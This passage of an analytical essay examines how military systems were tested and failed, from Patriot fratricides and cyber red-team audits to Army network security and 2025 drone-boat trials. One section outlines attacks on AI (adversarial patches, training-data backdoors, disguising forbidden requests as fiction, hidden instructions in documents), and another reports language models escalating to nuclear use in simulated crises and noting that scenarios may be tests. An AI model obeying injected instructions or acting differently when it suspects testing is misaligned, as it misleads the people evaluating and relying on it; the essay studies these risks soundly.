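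In the mid-1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, had asked for an indicator of climb or descent. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, and he remembers screaming at his boss about the indicator. The Navy's development process gave other experienced operators little chance to support him. RCA sent the Navy a requirements document, and the Navy met with RCA about it once, for a few hours. Engineers call this process the waterfall model, because each stage leads to the next with little feedback to earlier ones. By the time sailors could try the system, changing it would have been slow and expensive.

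A hard test might have turned Jaffe's objection to the design into a finding. But Ding reports that the test ranges let crews work out roughly where and when a threat would appear and what type it would be. GAO audited six weapons and found that the tests of five had not put people under realistic stress. In four, the operators were not typical, mostly because they were unusually skilled or experienced. GAO's auditors finished their fieldwork in March 1988, so the disaster cannot have influenced their findings. However, the version of Aegis they examined was for a new class of destroyer, and its tests took place on land in New Jersey. Their criticisms are good evidence about how the Navy tested Aegis in general, but weaker evidence about the *Vincennes*.

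GAO had also warned that the Navy and the Army would deploy the Aegis cruiser and the Patriot before either had fully demonstrated its capabilities in representative combat conditions. The auditors were worried about shortages of simulated radar jammers and target aircraft. More jammers would have made the tests harder but would not have revealed this failure, which required a tense crew and a harmless aircraft. If every target in a test is hostile, the test can measure how fast a crew shoots but not whether it knows when to hold fire. The Aegis finding was lost because the tests did not provoke the failure.

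### How Patriot decides to fire

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects and tracks an object, and its computer compares the object's path with stored criteria to classify it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Patriot also sends a coded radio challenge, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. If no answer comes, the computer is more likely to classify the object as hostile. A symbol then appears on the operators' screen. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operators authorise it, and in automatic mode it fires unless they stop it.

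In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. Patriot inherited the mode from Safeguard, which was built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies suggested that the mode's rules were too "brittle" to handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

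In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles because the missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of an interception. The Army left the war with great confidence in that mode. Hawley mentions reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but calls them anecdotal.

In the same war, a known fault in Patriot was not fixed in time. When the system's computer ran for long periods, a timing error made its tracking less precise. Specialists had written a software patch but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Patriot failed to intercept a missile that hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers.

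### Two aircraft lost in 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed its two crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began descending towards its base, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery sent an encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge (Mode 4) and received no answer. An unencrypted challenge (Mode 1) might have identified the aircraft, but the battery did not have the codes loaded. The operators saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence,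 as their rules allowed.

The inquiry found problems on the British side too. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They had trained to recognise generic threats, but not false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

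Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, which let Patriot stay in automatic mode without firing. About ten days later, a battalion's system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers brought to ready status, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. The standby order had put a human decision back into the process, but the officer making that decision either did not know or did not remember that readying the launchers would let them fire automatically.

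### What testers and trainers already knew

Patriot's misclassification of the Tornado is the failure that most closely matches an earlier test finding. The analyst Paul Scharre, whom Ding quotes, writes that operational testing had identified the risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the fault or included it in the operators' training.

The Defense Science Board (2005) concluded that Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Its members were "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix, but suggested no reason. One possible reason is that IFF depends on equipment in every service's aircraft as well as in Patriot, so no single programme could have repaired it. The exercises had shown in general that friendly aircraft might fail to answer, but there is no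 sign that they had revealed the Tornado's particular fault, a power failure that the cockpit did not show.

The false missile track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 was harder to foresee. Ding attributes it to several Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft. In Patriot's initial operational test, testers had only one flight simulator and could test only one battery at a time, so interference between batteries was unlikely to appear.

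Hawley attributes the Army's inaction to complacency and bureaucracy. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the dangers of automated air defence and argued with the people developing Patriot and its training, but "got nowhere". The Army instead cut crews' training and experience. Programme offices had fixed schedules and budgets, and most serious evaluation came just before a milestone, when there was rarely time or money to redesign anything.

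The scale of the war also made rare errors likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot batteries, so the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If testers had run 1,000 realistic encounters without a wrongful engagement, they could have been 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 errors in a million encounters. No affordable series of live trials could have proved Patriot safe enough for that airspace, which is a reason to give more weight to the failures that testers did see.

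Experts also disagreed about the remedies. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, while Hawley doubts that people can stay alert through hours of watching a machine that is nearly always right. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from combat, since ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission. The Army later added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of Patriot's software upgrades, particularly when events did not go as planned.

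### Does hindsight make the warnings look clearer?

In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias can easily affect accident inquiries. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because it thought there was enough evidence to stop the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. But Hawley also describes the two losses as "incidents waiting to happen", a judgement that needs checking for the same bias.

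One check is whether anyone wrote the warning down before the event, and another is how closely it matched what happened.

| Warning | Written record from before? | Match with the later failure |
|---|---|---|
| Muddy torpedoes, 1938 | Yes, in letters between the fleet and the Bureau | Close |
| Jaffe's request for a climb or descent indicator | None cited; Jaffe recalled it later | Close |
| GAO's audit of Aegis tests | Yes, fieldwork ended in March 1988 | Loose |
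| Hawley's 1992 paper | Yes, though unpublished at the time | Right kind of error, no specific case |
| Patriot mistaking aircraft for missiles | Probably, in test records | Close for the Tornado |
| IFF failures in exercises | Probably, but the Board gave no dates | Partial |

The torpedoes and Patriot's misclassification hold up reasonably well under both checks. Jaffe's request is more open to doubt, because an engineer who lost many arguments in the 1970s would naturally remember the one that later mattered. Hawley has a dated paper, and a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that it had predicted everything. He accepts, though, that experts like him can predict the kinds of error that will happen but not when or how often. A programme manager with a long list of possible errors would not have learned from the paper which to fix first.

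Inquiries, like the histories of famous wargames, also favour the warnings that came true. To judge a decision fairly, it helps to consider how hard a check would have been when the warning arrived and how much was at stake. By this standard, the Bureau of Ordnance's decision is hard to defend, because Lockwood needed only a net and a few torpedoes. RCA's decision is harder to criticise, since a display has limited space and Jaffe's indicator was probably one request among many. There was reason to be cautious about tightening Patriot's criteria, because doing so might have let a real anti-radiation missile through, but telling the operators about the fault would have taken almost no effort.

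### How far rule-based failures apply to learned systems

Engineers wrote Patriot's criteria by hand and built the torpedo's out of coils and springs, whereas a machine-learning classifier derives its criteria from examples. But both kinds of system may give a definite wrong answer in conditions their makers did not expect, and operators who have seen them succeed many times may be slow to doubt them. Ding adds that military AI will still be software, bought through many of the same processes, so late and limited testing with real users is likely to cause the same trouble. The Bureau's habit of blaming crews did not depend on the torpedo's mechanism, and a maker of learned systems could easily fall into it.

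The comparison is weakest for diagnosis. The British inquiry could identify the criteria the Tornado had met and recommend narrower ones. With a neural network, investigators would have to infer the criteria by running many variations of the same scene. Retraining is also a less predictable fix. Findings about learned systems are therefore more likely to be lost when people try to identify the cause of a failure or confirm that a fix has worked.

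A learned system might also have avoided the mistake. With enough recordings of friendly jets descending to land, a classifier could have learned differences between a Tornado and a missile that Patriot's broad criteria did not capture. But if every friendly jet in those recordings had answered its IFF challenge, the classifier might have learned to rely on that answer and classified a Tornado with a dead transponder as hostile too.

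## Red-team assessments of software and AI systems

The Mark 14, Aegis and Patriot failed without enemy tampering. Cyber red teams try to break into a weapon's computers to find failures an enemy could cause. They have tested American weapons long enough to leave a public record of what they found and how programme offices responded. Most of that record concerns stolen passwords and open networks, with much less on machines that misinterpret sensor data.

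### How testers took over American weapons

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) draws on cybersecurity test reports from 2012 to 2017 on selected weapons and on interviews with officials from nine programmes. The testers mostly used simple methods. One team of two got into a weapon system in an hour and controlled all of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several programmes had installed commercial software without changing the default password, which testers looked up on the internet. One system gave ordinary users fewer rights than administrators but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

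Once inside, one team watched the operators' screens live and could manipulate the system. Another made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue. A Pentagon test official objected that the speed of a break-in is a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy could spend months or years on it. That is true, but it doesn't make the programmes more secure, since such an enemy could also break into a weapon that holds out for a few days.

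Operators often failed to notice the test teams. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators did not suspect one, because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. On another system, the intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but it was always red and the operators had stopped looking at it. The engineers Vaughan studied came to accept damaged seals in much the same way. An attack that idled a drone boat would be similarly hard to notice if the boat often went idle for no clear reason.

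Officials from one programme questioned the results, saying the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. Officials from another complained that testers had asked them for design details. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that the extra help makes up for testers having less time and money than real attackers. This reply is convincing for an attacker such as China but less so for a small militia. The officials' objection concerns how long an enemy would need to find a weakness, but the weakness exists either way. A programme office that doubted a result could have asked for a second team to start with no help and seen how far it got in a month.

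In one test report, GAO found that a programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment. The new test team used the same weaknesses to take control of the system. Programme officials said they had identified a solution and blamed contractor error for the failure to implement it. On another system, testers exploited ten weaknesses that earlier assessments had identified but nobody had fixed.

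The 1 in 20 figure comes from a single report, and GAO warned that its examples do not apply to all weapons. It withheld the weapons' names for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check what happened next. The tests probably also missed many weaknesses. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Another team could not fully assess a system that ran on the contractor's corporate network because it had no permission to attack that network. Teams also look for the easiest way in, so they do not list every weakness. Even so, many officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. They pointed to the security controls they had installed, although testers routinely defeated such controls.

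The Pentagon usually classifies information about weaknesses in weapons already in service as top secret or higher, so central officials who studied these weaknesses could not share what they learned with other programmes. Experts told GAO that designers could therefore repeat a flaw that testers had already found elsewhere. GAO accepted that there were good reasons for the secrecy, since spies target such information.

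GAO made no recommendations in 2018. In a 2021 follow-up, it found weapons contracts that omitted cybersecurity requirements, criteria for accepting the work, or ways to verify it. A contractor has little obligation to fix a weakness if its contract doesn't require security.

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, runs another series of cyber assessments, in which red teams attack networks during military exercises. It paid for 45 of them in the 2021 fiscal year, according to its report *Cyber Assessment Program*. In the next year's report, *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, the office counted 49 and saw some progress, with well-trained defenders doing better on networks that had begun to check every user and request instead of trusting anyone already inside. But the red teams lacked the staff and money to imitate a hostile state properly. A year later, DOT&E reported that relatively simple radio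 attacks had caused critical disruptions to missions.

According to the same report, many regional commands were asking for more realistic threats, and the command responsible for the Pacific was leading a change from training exercises to rehearsals of real missions. This is encouraging because forces that expect to fight soon have more reason to look for failures. But for the 2025 fiscal year, DOT&E had too little data to judge whether US Cyber Command's main set of linked tools worked or would survive an attack, and it repeated advice from its two previous annual reports.

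### A leaked memo about the Army's new network

One recent finding, about the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), can be traced from an internal warning to a large contract. NGC2 is a network that gives soldiers and commanders a shared picture of a battle. Soldiers use its applications to operate drones, among other things, though the network is not itself an autonomous system. Its core is Lattice, the Anduril software that ran the drone boats in the Navy's May 2025 exercise. In 2025 the Army awarded Anduril and its partners, including Palantir and Microsoft, about $100 million to build a prototype. Eight weeks later Anduril had a version working in a field test.

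*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, describes an internal Army memo of 5 September 2025 that Reuters saw. In it Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that the Army should treat the system as a "very high risk". “We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing,” Chiulli wrote. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. The Army had not checked the security of some of the outside companies' applications. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

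The missing log was a fault that would also have made other faults harder to investigate. If a red team or a spy had copied files from the prototype, nobody could have reconstructed what they took. The memo was a security review and did not report a break-in, but Chiulli predicted that an enemy was likely to gain lasting, undetected access. Chiulli had a reason to be frank, because an authorising official formally accepts responsibility for the risk of running a system.

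Chiulli also criticised how people were adding software. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quoted a line about a “rush to get capabilities into the system” without oversight. Pomerleau's outlet, Breaking Defense, broke the story on 1 October, a day after Anduril published an article about soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, who used the system to fire 26 howitzer missions much faster than crews with older equipment. Only Anduril's account was meant for the public, but both can be true because a network can be fast and insecure at once.

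Anduril replied that the memo was “an outdated snapshot” and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) described the problems as resolved. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, made a weaker claim, that the Army had helped the company in “triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities” and put mitigations in place. Triage sorts problems by urgency, and a mitigation can reduce a risk without removing the flaw.

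The leak came less than four weeks after the memo, but engineers can change access rules in days, so Anduril may well have been right. The Army could have settled the matter by retesting the new version against Chiulli's list and publishing at least the number of items still open.

Congress then limited the programme's funding, but the leak did not prompt the proposal. Garbarino (2025) had put it forward in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* on 27 August, nine days before Chiulli signed the memo. Under the proposal, the Army could spend no more than half of its NGC2 funds for the 2026 fiscal year until it had reported to Congress on its spending, testing and fielding plans, its use of encryption approved by the National Security Agency, and how the network would work with existing systems. According to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*, the final defence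 bill kept a similar limit. The Army could meet the amendment's terms with a plan for testing and no test results, although The Washington Times (2025) described the limit as holding back money until there was sufficient proof that the system worked.

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reviewed the Army's evaluation of a trial held in January and February 2026. The Army's testers wrote that the trial had validated key capabilities. They called the radio and satellite links resilient and effective, although the trial had not fully stressed them, and left a review of the system's vulnerabilities to later events. In June the Army chose Anduril to lead the network's shared data layer, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported, under a ten-year contract that DefenseScoop (2026) valued at up to $20 billion. A month later, the Army tested the system in combat-like conditions in the Californian desert.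 The Army does not have to spend the full amount, but acting on a bad result from that test would have meant reversing a decision it had already made.

According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), officials at the desert trial told reporters that every application now went through code scans and technical reviews before soldiers used it. They said that Army Cyber Command had assessed the network's defences over the past year, and that monitoring software had isolated an oddly behaving application in recent testing. These measures address Chiulli's complaint about unchecked applications, but the officials were less specific about whether the network now restricts what each user can see and records what they do.

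They were open about some other problems. Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the system, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup. Heat also caused problems with the equipment, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans*. A general told reporters that the system was “ready but not done”. That may be a sensible way to buy software, which is never finished, but it leaves no clear deadline for fixing the remaining faults.

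### What a red team tries against AI

Red teams attack AI systems through the information the systems receive as well as through their passwords and networks. A team testing image recognition may add noise to a picture that is too faint for a person to see but changes the software's answer. In the field, it may use camouflage, decoys or a printed patch that the software mistakes for another object. A team with access to the training data can plant mislabelled pictures in it so that the finished system fails whenever a certain mark appears. These attacks are easier when the team can inspect the model than when it can see only the model's answers.

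Autonomy software, which turns sensor data into actions, gives a red team more to attack. The team can jam the machine's radio link, feed it false satellite positions or create situations its designers did not expect. The team can also exploit correct behaviour: if a drone boat always stops when something crosses its bow, a few cheap floats could hold it in place. Attacks on a language model are written in words. The team might disguise a forbidden request as fiction, or hide instructions in a document that the model has to summarise.

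DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in 2020 to develop defences against such attacks. Much of its work is public, including a library of attacks and defences and a testbed for comparing them. Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, also released more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. They found that patches were much harder to make work outdoors, where angle and light vary, but some still fooled the software. Laboratory results can therefore overstate how well an attack works even when the weakness is real.

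GARD mostly studied research models. Its successor, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is meant to build a red team that attacks military systems such as autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft, combining techniques that fool AI with cyberattacks and electronic jamming. Because the targets are military systems, the results should be much more useful to commanders, and the Pentagon will probably keep most of them secret.

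In 2024 DARPA passed GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering since August 2025. The office had already offered the public rewards for finding bias in a chatbot. It then ran a crowdsourced pilot on military medicine with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared three language models, according to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. MeriTalk reported that they identified more than 800 vulnerabilities. The Pentagon announced that total itself, which shows that an armed force can publish bad news about AI. Publishing it was easier in this case because no weapon or major contract depended on the result.

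The office also promotes the technology it tests. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2025) that the pilot complemented the work of a new cell set up to speed the adoption of generative AI. Such an office has good access to the systems but may be reluctant to publish a finding that would stop one.

Independent testers are not yet well equipped to take over. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the Pentagon's testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI. The test office has since lost nearly 100 civilian posts, according to *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (DOT&E, 2026) described plans to make more use of contractors' own test data and to build diagnostics into software. The diagnostics could supply the logs that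 investigators of autonomous systems often lack. The contractors' data would save time, but disclosure will be selective if a company chooses which runs to hand over. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* (Federation of American Scientists) proposed that the Pentagon conduct adversarial tests before deploying any AI system, instead of relying on pilot programs.

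### Language models in simulated crises

University researchers have tested language models in fictional international crises and published their methods. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had a model play the leaders of eight fictional countries for 14 turns. On each turn, each country chose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tried five models from three starting points (no initial conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack), ran each combination ten times, and scored each action by its severity.

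All five models escalated, sometimes in sudden, hard-to-predict jumps, and they tended to build up arms even from the quiet start. A few runs included nuclear attacks, most often by a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Ten runs for each combination were enough to show that such choices happen, but too few to measure how often rare ones occur. If a model never launches a nuclear weapon in ten runs, its true rate of launching one could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

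Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models play the same game. The models' broad approach was similar to the humans', but their particular actions differed and could be more aggressive. Simulated team members also agreed with each other too readily. An armed force that used such models to play the enemy might therefore get a less varied opponent than it would with real officers.

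Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested seven newer models on 400 expert-written scenarios in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, and found that some recommended escalation much more readily than others. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) set three models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive under a deadline. Like the prosecutor in the persuasion model, a sponsor who tested it only without deadlines could have truthfully reported that it was cautious.

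This work avoids many of the pressures on military testers. The researchers do not sell the models or depend on a command for promotion, and other people can rerun their experiments. They instead have an incentive to report alarming behavior, because a model that starts a simulated nuclear war attracts more attention than one that asks for talks. Their games also differ greatly from military practice, since no armed force is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use. A developer can dismiss each study as a test of an old model, as Anduril dismissed the Army's memo, but escalation has reappeared in several generations of models. The outputs of some recent models also mention that the scenario may be a test, so their restraint in a simulated crisis is weaker evidence of how they would behave in a real one.

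### Why a red team cannot measure everyday failure

A red team can prove that a failure is possible by causing it once, but it cannot work out how often the system will fail in normal use. The 800 findings from the medical pilot do not give a failure rate, because the participants were trying to find faults and the total does not show how many attempts they made. Even a count of attempts would give only the success rate of those attacks.

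A system's error rate in use depends on how often each situation arises as well as on how the system handles it. Suppose a drone misidentifies 40% of the vehicles that carry a deceptive patch and 0.1% of all others. If one vehicle in 10,000 carries a patch, the overall error rate is (0.0001 × 40%) + (0.9999 × 0.1%), or about 0.104%, hardly more than the 0.1% without patches. If half of the vehicles carry one, it is about 20%. The red team would report 40% in both cases. A programme manager could truthfully call the patch rare before a war, but the enemy decides how many vehicles carry it and would use more once it learned the patch worked.

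A red team that finds nothing provides only weak evidence that a system is free of faults, particularly if the team had 41 hours and could not test the contractor's network. It also might not have found the faults behind Patriot's errors in 2003, when nobody was attacking the software. Testers have to look for such failures by running the system for long periods in ordinary conditions and counting the errors and the hours.

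## Field exercises with today's drones and drone boats

In the US Navy's drone-boat trials of 2025, boats failed while leaving harbour, waiting for orders or passing one another, even though nobody was attacking their software. Sailors, testers and bystanders recorded many of these failures, but the public heard of them mainly through leaks. There is therefore fairly good evidence of what happened in individual failures, but poor evidence of how often they occur.

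### Replicator's deadline

Several of the trials tested equipment for Replicator, a programme that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced in August 2023. It aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to deter China. *Move Fast and Scale*, by Hicks and Aaron Sherman, who was her speechwriter, gives an insiders' account. The armed services nominated the systems, and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, helped clear obstacles.

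Hicks and Sherman complain that many Pentagon offices could each stop a programme while none could approve one alone. They wanted all of these offices, including the testers, to share responsibility for delivering quickly. That probably sped up the paperwork, but a tester's job includes saying no, which is harder for someone who also answers for the deadline. They also publicly disclosed only what they thought necessary, to keep details from China. This made it hard for outsiders to learn how many systems were in trials, let alone how often they worked.

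### May: the boats stop

The May exercise, after which four sailors warned of possible deaths, involved more than 30 boats and a combat ship off California. More than a dozen of the boats rejected their inputs and then idled as a fail-safe, according to the *Wall Street Journal* passages quoted in the blog post *“Fake It till You Make It,” Huh?* (2025). The fail-safe worked as designed, and stopping is probably the best response on an empty sea, but here it left more than a dozen boats drifting near other vessels. A tester who checked only whether the fail-safe worked would have recorded a success and missed the danger reported by the sailors who spent the night towing boats.

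The boats all relied on Lattice, so one fault in a shared configuration could have caused all of the failures, which numbered more than a dozen among some 30 boats. If so, the failure rate of about 40% shows how many boats such a fault can disable, but is little evidence of how often one occurs. A fleet of crewed boats with different skippers would be unlikely to fail together in this way.

Martin Chomsky reported in Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that Anduril later said engineers had fixed a software fault before testing resumed. The company argued that large events combine systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for such problems to appear. If the fix worked, it met the sailors' most urgent demand, for a corrected software configuration. The sailors had also asked for someone to vet the configuration, and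 had complained of security violations and of misleading guidance from the company, which a software fix would not address. The Navy's statement that it had handled the exercise safely doesn't settle these points either.

### June: three minutes in a marina

The capsizing of 23 June was harder to keep quiet, because it threw the towboat's captain into the water at a marina and the Navy had to call the Coast Guard and the harbour patrol. About a week later, DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* described the accident, citing several sources. A Navy spokesperson said that an “inadvertent command” had turned the engine on, and that everyone involved had immediately stopped work for a safety review. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction.

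Katrina Manson's *Project Maven*, in the extract on Isegoria, gives much more detail. The boat was a GARC (Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft), a 16-foot speedboat made by BlackSea Technologies and running autonomy software from the defence contractor L3Harris. In autonomous mode it had to keep 80 metres away from every other object, which it could not do while tied to another boat. It sped off, speeding up and slowing down, and swung from side to side until the towboat capsized. Then it turned round and drove fast towards the capsized boat. Another captain steered his own vessel between the drone and the man in the water, and a third boat pulled him out.

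The safety investigation blamed a mistake by the dock operator. That mistake explains how the boat entered autonomous mode, and the 80-metre rule probably explains why it ran. Neither explains why it came back, which broke the rule, and Manson writes that the reasons remain unclear. Software breakdowns could account for the return, but the Reuters source who described them was one anonymous person talking about two accidents together. The boat's logs might show which explanation is right.

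L3Harris replied that the operator was not its employee and that its software had controlled many kinds of craft. Both statements could be true and still not explain the return. Engineers later added a physical button and a clearer mode display, which should make it harder to switch a boat on by accident but would not change what the software does if it starts while the boat is attached to a tow rope.

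The investigation also led rival companies to start sharing safety lessons, although companies competing for the same contract normally have good reason to keep their faults private. L3Harris and Anduril had both written software for the GARC that was being tested in the trial that day, so a lesson about towing the boat was useful to both.

### July and August: faults at a showcase

The collision at the July showcase began when one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) used the footage to identify the stalled boat as a Corsair, made by Saronic, and the other as a GARC.

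The software problem explains why one boat stopped, but not why the other failed to avoid it. A wave that hit the GARC just before the impact may have thrown it off course. People can also steer a GARC by remote control, so the video cannot show whether software or a person was steering. The collision shows why idling is a doubtful fail-safe in a group, since a stopped boat is safe only if every other boat can see it and turn.

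After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. The collision may have prompted the pause, but the Pentagon did not explain it, and Reuters did not report whose software was running on either boat. The Navy office that bought drone boats also came under review. Its head, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, had lost the post in May, before the June and July accidents, after the Navy's inspector general substantiated a complaint against him. In April the office had announced on LinkedIn a successful demonstration of software for the GARC, calling it "a major step forward".

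Another event in August was supposed to showcase Replicator's technology. DroneXL (2025), summarising a *Wall Street Journal* story of 26 September, reported that a BlackSea boat lost its steering and drifted away, and that technical problems delayed the launch of an Anduril drone. Participants also told the newspaper that software on several boats had misidentified objects or failed to identify them.

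The misidentifications may matter more than the drifting boat, and they are much easier to miss. When software mistakes a buoy for a boat, there may be no visible sign, so someone has to compare its list of objects with what was really there. Some participants called the event a success and said mishaps were part of taking risks. But others familiar with Replicator said the Defense Innovation Unit had not rigorously tested its vehicles and software before buying them. If they were right, the showcase served as the missing earlier test, in front of the people it was meant to impress.

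Replicator delivered hundreds of systems by its August deadline instead of thousands. The Pentagon moved the work to a new group under Special Operations Command.

### Anduril's case for failing in tests

In November 2025 an aircraft over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida released an Altius, a winged Anduril drone that can carry out surveillance or deliver munitions, and it nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes an Air Force test summary that included both crashes. Reuters also verified an earlier video from a US Army exercise at Hohenfels, Germany, in January, which shows a Ghost X, Anduril's small helicopter drone, spinning out of control and crashing near soldiers.

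An Anduril spokesperson said that test failures were a “natural – and intentional – part” of improving its products. Madeline Hart also defended the company, arguing that an explosion on a test range is better than one on the battlefield and that testing to failure helped America build better weapons during the Cold War. Hart has a forthcoming book with the chief technology officer of Palantir, Anduril's partner on the Army's new command network. Her argument is still a good one, because if a system never fails in testing, the tests are probably too easy.

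Whether it covers these failures depends on what the tests were for. Testers who fly a drone in stronger and stronger winds to find its limit intend to crash it. The first Eglin test was meant to find out whether the Altius could do its basic job of taking flight and conducting surveillance. Anduril had described the Altius as battle-ready and said it had sent hundreds to Ukraine. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said in March that the drones had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The company could reply that it was trying a new version or launch method, and it did say that it was constantly proving new capabilities. The test's written objective and the drone's software version would show whether that applied at Eglin.

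A failure is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and Anduril has some good examples. Before another Altius trial, checks at a separate site found that a software problem made the launch tube recoil dangerously. The company paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone two days later. It traced the Ghost X's spin at Hohenfels to a rotor, tested a repair, and said that soldiers then flew the drone successfully in the exercise. Anduril is the source for the cause, fix and retest in both cases. The Air Force confirmed that the Altius demonstration took place but declined to say more.

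The Pentagon announced a further purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million, on the day of the Air Force demonstration. Officials had presumably been preparing the purchase for months, and the contract was partly for testing and training, so the timing is not evidence of a cover-up. But the demonstration's results came too late to influence the decision to buy.

Anduril's figures for successful use are hard to interpret. The company said that one Army brigade had flown the Ghost X for more than 200 hours on nearly 400 sorties, an average of about half an hour each, and had performed “300 percent more effectively” against the opposing force than units without it. Chomsky's article does not define effectiveness, and the brigade may also have performed better because it had extra training, more attention from the manufacturer or better commanders. An Army spokesperson said that the Ghost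 X performed strongly in several climates but that its power management needed work in extreme cold.

### What Ukraine found out

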